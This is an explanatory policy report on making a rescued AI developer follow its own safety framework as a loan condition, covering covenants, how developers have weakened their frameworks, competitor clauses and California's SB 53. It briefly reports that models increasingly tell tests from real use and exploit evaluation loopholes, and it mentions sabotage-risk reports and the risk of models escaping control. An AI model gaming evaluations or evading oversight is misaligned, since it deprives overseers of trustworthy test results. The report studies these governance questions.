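# Binding a rescued AI developer to its own safety framework

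## Safety frameworks, rescues and the proposal to join them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Examples include the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Developers write these documents themselves and can generally change them when they like.

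A rescue, or bailout, is government money or credit that keeps a failing firm from collapse. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have rescued a leading AI developer, but American politicians, executives and campaigners have argued for a year about whether theirs should. A government that did so could require the developer to follow its own safety framework as a condition of the rescue.

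### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first developer adopted such a policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more later joined them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most such efforts remain voluntary. A few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

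Most safety frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model crosses a stated capability threshold. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as limits on who may use it, filters that block dangerous requests, or protection of its files against theft.

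Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the help with what the same person could do using the tools available in 2021, so repeating what a search engine would have found that year does not count.

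Developers start by testing the model. They have worked with biologists to write questions about dangerous work and compared the model's answers with those of experts. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. Staff then compare the results with the description of the threshold. If OpenAI's staff conclude that a model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI has promised to have security controls in place while it develops the model, and not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The threshold above High, called Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could, with the right equipment connected, make a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. For a Critical model, OpenAI promises safeguards during development,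 whether or not it plans a release.

Developers do act on such commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies interpreted an unclear result cautiously, but a developer short of money might have concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. The tests have also become less dependable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation.

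The twelve frameworks differ a good deal, which matters to anyone thinking of turning one into a contract. METR finds capability thresholds in all of them except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, and conditions for halting development in eight. Meta writes that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the danger, while xAI outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A contract that enforced xAI's wording would therefore bind it to very little, unlike one that enforced Meta's. All twelve frameworks contain safeguards for deployment, some form of oversight, and a passage on how the developer will update the document.

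### What a rescue is, and how a covenant works

Governments have three main ways to support a failing firm financially. They can lend it money when private lenders refuse or would charge ruinous rates. They can guarantee a private loan by promising to repay it if the firm cannot, so they may never have to pay anything. They can also buy shares in the firm, which gives it cash and makes the government a part-owner.

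American rescues have mixed these freely. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 Open Markets Institute report by the lawyer Matthew Scherer, lists $250 million in loan guarantees for the defence contractor Lockheed in 1971, $1.5 billion in guarantees for Chrysler after its near-bankruptcy in 1979, and the cash injections, guarantees and purchases of bad assets that propped up the banks in 2008. General Motors and Chrysler then received $80 billion between them, part of it as loans that kept them running through bankruptcy. Scherer also counts what the legal scholar Cheryl Block called covert bailouts, such as tax relief or an exemption from regulation, where no money visibly changes hands.

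The rescue terms are the conditions in the loan, guarantee or share purchase, and they are usually written as covenants. A covenant is a promise in a financing contract, such as an ordinary bank loan, that gives the funder stated rights if it is broken.

1. The borrower promises something, for example to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings.
2. It reports. Every quarter the finance chief sends the bank the figures and signs a statement that the firm has kept the promise.
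3. If the firm has broken the promise, and does not put matters right within any grace period, it is in default. The bank may then use the rights in the contract, which can include refusing further money or demanding the whole loan back at once.
4. The bank may instead grant a waiver, which means that it agrees to overlook the breach, often for a fee or in return for tighter terms. Banks do this a lot, because a borrower that has to repay everything at once may go bankrupt and repay nothing.

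A covenant can cover conduct as well as money, so a government could use one to make the borrower promise not to release a model that has crossed a given threshold until specified safeguards are in place. In a guarantee, the government would take the same promise from the borrower in return for guaranteeing the debt. A share purchase is harder because the government would have no debt to call in if the developer broke its promise. The contract would need another remedy, such as extra votes or a right to sell the shares back at a fixed price.

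The US government has already attached a condition on research to federal money. The CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing, bars recipients from certain research and licensing work with "foreign entities of concern", and a recipient that breaks the rule may have to return the full amount. The example comes from the AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*. The subsidy is for firms that were not failing, so it is weak evidence of what a government can get a firm to accept in a crisis.

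The conditions that Scherer describes from past rescues mostly concern pay and were poorly drafted. The 2001 airline rescue required only that executives forgo pay rises for two years. The 2008 bank rescue banned new contracts with "golden parachutes", or large severance packages, but left existing ones alone. The chief executive of General Motors still left with $20 million in March 2009, after the company had taken more than $17 billion in public money. A safety covenant could fail in the same way, because it binds a developer only to what its text covers.

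### The argument over an AI bailout

The American argument started in early November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a *Wall Street Journal* event that she expected a federal "backstop" to help the company finance its data centres. On the same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government would probably end up as "the insurer of last resort". Friar soon wrote that the word "backstop" had muddied her point, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and offered easier permitting and power generation instead, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout?*. On 24 November Sacks added that AI investment made up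 half of economic growth, that a reversal would risk recession, and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Scherer interprets this as the start of a bailout campaign. On its face the statement is compatible with Sacks's earlier refusal, but it is also the sort of argument that usually comes before a rescue.

Almost all the policy reports of 2026 oppose a rescue. Scherer argues that AI developers are not like banks, since households do not keep their bill money at OpenAI. OpenAI also employs roughly 4,000 people, compared with General Motors' 242,000 in 2008, and Scherer argues that ordinary bankruptcy would let such a firm restructure or close in an orderly way. Scherer would let failing AI companies fail, and so proposes no rescue terms. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, also opposes a bailout but argues that if one happens, any relief should bring "commensurate public benefits",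 such as public equity stakes.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks the bailout has begun. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists federal investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres and a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. In West (2026), *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, the institute's co-director Sarah Myers West urged the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026 to stop a bailout "arguably already underway". The institute uses "bailout" broadly. A loan to a power station helps AI companies, but it does not save a developer from collapse or give the government a say over how anyone tests a model.

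Meanwhile the idea of public ownership gained ground for reasons that had little to do with failure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that on 5 June President Trump said of a public partnership in the AI companies that "it would be a beautiful thing". The government already held stakes in Intel and IBM, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half of the AI companies, but no legal mechanism for such a stake existed, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. In early July the *Financial Times* reported that Altman was floating a plan for the leading AI companies to give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. On 1 October Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI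 and Anthropic*, reported that when *TIME* asked Trump about stakes in the two companies, he replied "I might. Maybe I could do that". A gift of shares from a company worth $850 billion would make the government a part-owner without a rescue, so it would already have its own money to lose when a crisis came.

Opponents of a bailout grew more insistent in the second half of 2026. In August, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, urged Democrats to refuse to bail out the industry. On 20 November the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, wrote in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) that financial markets "increasingly look to be buckling" under the AI industry's contradictions, and asked the party to rule out public funds "under any circumstance". Five days later Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in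 *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, attacked a bill to speed up permits as a disguised bailout. Sacks had offered easier permitting a year earlier in place of a bailout. The same few people wrote much of this material, and since they want no rescue, they have little reason to draft terms for one.

AI Now has the most detailed list of conditions, which covers all federal support for data centres. It includes a ban on share buybacks, a $5 million cap on executive pay, monthly reporting, and automatic repayment for breaches, with independent data used instead of the company's own claims. Automatic repayment is meant to remove the option of waiving a breach. Neither the list nor Ramzanali's brief remark on relief covers safety frameworks or model testing, and nobody seems to have published a proposal to tie rescue money to a developer's framework. AI Now also warns against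 using its conditions to justify additional federal funding. The same warning would apply to any such proposal, because a safety covenant could help a bad bailout win support.

### A short negotiation and a changeable text

A government's bargaining power over a failing firm is greatest just before it pays, because afterwards it has only the rights it wrote into the contract. The time to bargain can be very short. Regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023 and had guaranteed all its deposits by Sunday evening. A government that cannot risk refusing a rescue will also get little in return for agreeing to one. In Scherer's account, the bank's wealthy clients spent that weekend pressing the government, and it gave way. Congress was in a stronger position in 1970, when it refused to save the Penn Central railroad and let it go bankrupt.

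A developer controls its own safety framework, so if the rescue terms say only that the borrower shall comply with it, the developer could weaken its obligations by rewriting the framework. For example, if OpenAI changed "novice" to "expert" in its High threshold for biological weapons, a model that helps novices would no longer trigger the safeguards, and OpenAI would still be complying with the terms. A rescued firm would also have a motive to do this, because safety testing brings in no revenue. Ramzanali expects the big technology companies to cut spending on cost centres, including research, if the AI boom ends.

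A government could deal with this in three ways, separately or together. It could write a fixed version of the framework into the contract, so that one dated text stays binding whatever the developer publishes later. It could require change approval, so that the developer needs the government's consent for some or all revisions. Or it could set its own minimum requirements, which apply whatever the framework says.

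None of these settles who judges the model. OpenAI once reported that its deep research model, before safeguards, was on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Under a covenant, a great deal of public money could depend on whether such a model had crossed the line or only come close, and the contract would have to specify whether the developer, an official or an outside tester decides that.

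## How developers have revised their frameworks

Seven of the twelve developers published a total of nineteen revisions to their frameworks between October 2024 and July 2026, and eight of those were Anthropic's. The other five still have their first versions, and Magic's dates from July 2024.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version and compared them. As of September 2026 the newest were:

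| Developer | Framework | Newest version | Versions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 9 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2.0, 7 July 2026 | 2 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | 4 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, 7 April 2026 | 2 |
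| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | 2 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | 1 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | 1 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | 1 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | 1 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | 1 |

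Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its framework as the newest in mid-November 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the company's April 2025 framework.

Both companies also have a second document, written to meet new legal requirements. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, released in May 2026. On its release, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. A contract that referred only to the borrower's "safety framework" would leave room for dispute about which document it meant. It could also go out of date before anyone signed it. Six of the twelve developers whose frameworks METR surveyed in December 2025 have since replaced them, including Meta, whose promise to "stop development" METR quoted.

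### Counting what changed

Zhu traced twelve of the nineteen revisions commitment by commitment. A commitment is any statement in which the developer undertakes to do something, in terms ranging from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version, then searched the new text for commitments that had no predecessor. This gave 710 commitments in all, which Zhu classed as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added or relocated. Relocated commitments remain only in another document or in a list of recommendations.

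A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold or trigger that sets it off, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer must disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength does not count. The strongest terms are "must" and "will", followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may", and finally "recommend". Zhu borrowed some rules from statutory drafting. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because readers could rely on every item, but not if it begins with "for example".

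Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed in this direction. In version 2 of its framework, Meta dropped its promise not to release a model at its "high" risk threshold. Its changelog clearly records the switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu codes the change as announced.

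Google DeepMind only partly announced the changes in version 3.0 of its framework. The older text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. DeepMind deleted that figure, leaving only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It announced that it had "sharpened" the thresholds but did not mention removing the figure.

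Other changes were not announced. The first version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Version 2 leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the company's changelog covers this change.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. It has two forms, because partly announced changes can go on either side:

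strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0 had 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31, and did not announce the other 27. The rate of silent changes is 67% under the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and 31% under the lenient measure, which does not. Anthropic's account of this revision ran to about 14,000 words, so its length does not explain the omissions. In Zhu's data, the number of separate items in a changelog correlates more strongly with a lower rate of silent changes than its length does, although eight revisions are too few to measure either relationship well.

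xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. Across the other eight revisions, 252 of 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading, which is 64%, and 118 were silent on the lenient reading, which is 30%. The rate was no lower in the five revisions that came after California's law on these documents took effect in January 2026 than in the three before it.

The direction of the changes matters more to a funder. Across all twelve revisions, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The 230 include changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, and without those the share is 70%. Counting the 173 new commitments as material changes lowers the 75% share to about 48%, but a new promise to publish a report does not replace an old promise to withhold a model.

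Developers were also less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers tend to mention the part of the framework they have loosened, but often leave out that it is looser. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The people who write changelogs may record only the changes they had in mind, or companies may advertise what they add and keep quiet about what they relax. The pattern fits the second explanation better, but Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. Under either explanation, a government relying on a borrower's changelog would be misled.

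Zhu acknowledges a serious weakness in these numbers, which is that no other person coded the changes independently. A Claude model made the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after spot-checking 45. When the model repeated the task three times, its answers differed from the reviewed codes often enough that Zhu went back over 249 rows. The corrections lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so only the strict rate looks fairly robust.

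Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty rows. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on whether a change was material, but their agreement on whether the developer had announced it was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. All of these models come from Anthropic, whose policy supplies more versions than any other developer's. It is unknown whether that affected the coding, but Zhu has released the materials so that humans can repeat it. There is no benchmark from another industry, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

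A redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every edit, lets readers see what changed in a revision. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one redlined revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments. All five are visible in the redline, but someone who read only Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed or misunderstood two of them. The redline does not show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken the framework, so Zhu wants developers to list every material change with its direction. California and the EU already require some explanation of revisions, but neither requires such a list.

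A version number also doesn't always identify a single text. Developers have replaced a published file nine times without changing its label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but in March 2025 Meta changed the scope of version 1.1 so that it no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones. Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can't check its public changelog against the texts.

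### How much the frameworks promised to begin with

A funder also needs to know how much a framework contained before anyone weakened it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for the nonprofit SaferAI. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

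These scores are low by design, because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with the developers' own best practices. A company that matched the best developer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median developer scored 20%. Seven of the twelve developers scored nothing for internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

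The scores are based on the commitments written in each framework, so they underrate developers that do more than they write down and overrate those that ignore their own policies. They also apply to the late 2025 versions, and Anthropic has since replaced the text that scored 34%.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues concluded that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. The lost figure in DeepMind's research threshold is one of their examples. Zhu's comparison of the same revisions turns up others. xAI's draft of February 2025 had committed it to having outsiders attack its safeguards to find weak points, and in the August version the outsiders were gone. DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is acceptably safe, after further testing. In the new version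 it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". Where DeepMind had named three internal councils, it now wrote "appropriate governance function".

xAI went further in June 2026. Its previous text had allowed deployment only if the model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. That is a lax limit, but an outsider could check it. The new version replaced it with a general judgement about whether each risk is acceptable.

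### OpenAI's competitor clause

DeepMind's version 3.0 also made comparisons with competitors part of its deployment decisions. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several developers measure their risk against one another, all their standards could fall. OpenAI's framework has the clearest version of such comparisons.

In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company presented version 2 as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. The revision also added a competitor clause, which is a passage letting a developer lower its safeguards if rivals do not match them. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower what it requires of itself in that area. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a release raises the danger to everyone, so that its own safeguards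 prevent less harm than before. It set four conditions:

1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the risks have changed in this way.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its safeguards.
3. It has assessed that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It still keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause would be much worse without these limits, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and an outsider could easily check only the public acknowledgement. The third condition gets easier to meet as the situation gets worse, because once a dangerous system is widely available, a developer can plausibly argue that one more adds little risk. The fourth requires a comparison with a rival's safeguards, which the rival may not disclose in detail and which are easy to exceed if they are very poor.

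Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy had been to release nothing above "medium risk". OpenAI had also dropped political manipulation from the framework and planned to address it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

Zhu codes the competitor clause as announced because it is item eleven in OpenAI's changelog. But 30 of the 32 material changes that version 2 made to existing commitments weakened them. One weakening that the changelog omits is a footnote about derived models, which are made by compressing a model or training it further and can behave differently from the original. Under the footnote, a derived model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the original was below the High threshold.

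OpenAI could use the competitor clause without changing its framework, which is a problem for a funder. Rescue terms that bound OpenAI to the exact text of version 2 would include that clause, so OpenAI could lower its safeguards and still fully comply.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's framework had a similar escape clause from the start. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any rival about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and most people noticed the promise in the main text instead. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which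 implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in stages. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" and allowed its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, to approve interim measures that gave equivalent assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause, and this time Anthropic explained the change at length.

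Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now has two columns instead of a single set of commitments. One lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry would need to do, which it will "strive to advance" but does not promise to follow alone. The two can differ widely. In the current text, version 3.4 (2026), one threshold covers AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For the industry, it recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced groups from stealing the model, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND.

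Version 3.0 also introduced a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and some internal ones, and explains why Anthropic thinks continuing is justified. Anthropic also publishes a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments.

When it announced the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that the old one had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk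 was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies end, more powerful models are already available.

Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic expected that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible without help. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". These reasons rested on the argument that one firm cannot hold back alone. Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

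Many people saw Anthropic's revision as a broken promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, agree that Anthropic let its pause commitment appear more binding than it was, as critics complained, and failed to correct that impression. They think some people will now reasonably have less confidence in its new commitments. They also expect that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Deploying without safeguards used to mean breaking a public promise, which would have drawn scrutiny. They think a Risk Report admitting that the danger is too high would not cause the same reaction.

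But their view became more positive as they studied the text. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better for Anthropic to admit this than to keep a promise it would not follow. They thought that keeping the commitment and then using the footnote would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They valued the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explains its reasons for proceeding in such a structured way, and they noted that Anthropic had lowered none of its existing safeguards. They still worried that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them, and that other developers would copy the looser commitments without the reports.

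Zhu classes 56 of 60 changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 as weakened, removed or relocated. This is compatible with Williams and Freund's assessment because they looked at the protections Anthropic was running in early 2026, while Zhu counted promises, many of them about models that did not yet exist. A lender cares about both, but a covenant is most useful for future models, so Zhu's count is more worrying for rescue terms. Honesty is also a weaker justification for withdrawing a promise made in a contract. A company that cannot keep a voluntary promise may do best to withdraw it openly, but a borrower that has taken public money for the same promise owes something in return for being released from it.

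Version 3.0 also reversed the competitor clause. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up, whereas it now starts from more modest ones and raises them in certain circumstances. If it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall protection, and will delay if it has to. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether these circumstances apply, and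 will have to use its best judgement.

### Rewriting, weakening and reinterpreting

In these histories, developers rewrite a framework's text, weaken what it requires of them, or reinterpret it, applying it differently without changing the text. A contract that guards against one of these may not prevent the others.

Rewriting is the easiest to police, since anyone with both versions can compare them. It is often harmless and sometimes an improvement. When Google DeepMind revised its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, it strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. A developer can also adopt measures that its framework doesn't yet include. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused part of its training for two weeks while it tightened security, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It had early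 evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It also concluded that it needed to go beyond its current framework, and promised to revise the document. Rescue terms that forbade all rewriting would have hindered that revision. For changes like these, prompt notice and a copy of both versions would probably be enough.

Deciding whether a revision weakens a framework requires comparing the developer's obligations before and after it. Zhu's coders readily agreed on whether a change was material but found it much harder to agree on whether the developer had disclosed it, which suggests that disputes would arise over disclosure. A covenant would therefore work better if it depended on the change itself rather than on how well the developer explained it.

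A developer can also weaken its commitments without changing the main text of its framework. OpenAI's competitor clause allows this with no revision at all. Anthropic's plan for its automated research threshold draws on goals in its Roadmap, a separate document that Anthropic can change. Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. Rescue terms that bound Anthropic to its Responsible Scaling Policy but not to its Roadmap would leave it free to change part of the commitment.

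Reinterpreting a framework leaves less evidence than other ways of revising it. Anthropic published some of its own cases in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its policy. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, which on one reading it should have done. In one domain, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, which seems fair. But it also revised the policy to fit what it had done, extending the interval between tests to six months and replacing the specified margin with a more general requirement. Under a loan agreement, these might have been small breaches followed by a change in terms, with the borrower judging the breaches and setting the new terms.

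A larger case came in February 2026. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The decision about Opus 4.6 may well have been right, and Anthropic had given general reasons for the rewrite. Still, a government that had made a loan conditional on version 2.2 would have had little way to check the decision, and after version 3.0 it would have had no threshold to check it against.

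Anthropic has revised the replacement threshold more than once. In version 3.0 it covered models able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling progress. Anthropic described most of the changes in that version as clarifications, but Zhu coded four of the five material ones as weakenings. Version 3.4 specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic explained that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

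Under version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to keep the company to its public mission. If a government made that text a condition of a rescue loan without adding anything, an employee of the borrower would interpret the loan's conditions.

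## What the law already requires of a published framework

California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. The European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to much the same. A government planning a rescue would therefore start with some legal duties already in place. But the California, New York and European rules all leave the developer in control of what its framework says.

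### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, the law lets companies design their own risk practices because they hold most of the expertise, and it gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

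The act requires a framework only from large frontier developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the act in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

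The revenue test suits a rescue poorly, because a developer whose revenue fell below $500 million would leave the large category the following year and no longer have to follow its framework. The biggest companies' revenue would have to collapse to fall that far, but a smaller company in trouble could get there quickly. The computing test could also miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

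A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

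The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. However, the act sets no capability thresholds or minimum safeguards. A developer can probably meet the outside testing requirement by explaining that it decides case by case whether to use outside testers, which is roughly the approach OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ended up with.

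The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that the act does not define a material modification. The act also does not specify what a justification must contain.

Several other duties give outsiders something to check the framework against:

- Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
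- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it is following its framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is exempt.
- It must not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company has broken the act.

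The act's whistleblower protection could help a federal lender, which might otherwise learn of a problem only from the borrower's reports. But it covers reports of breaches of the act and of specific, substantial dangers to the public. An employee who reported only a breach of the loan terms might have no protection, so the rescue terms would have to provide it.

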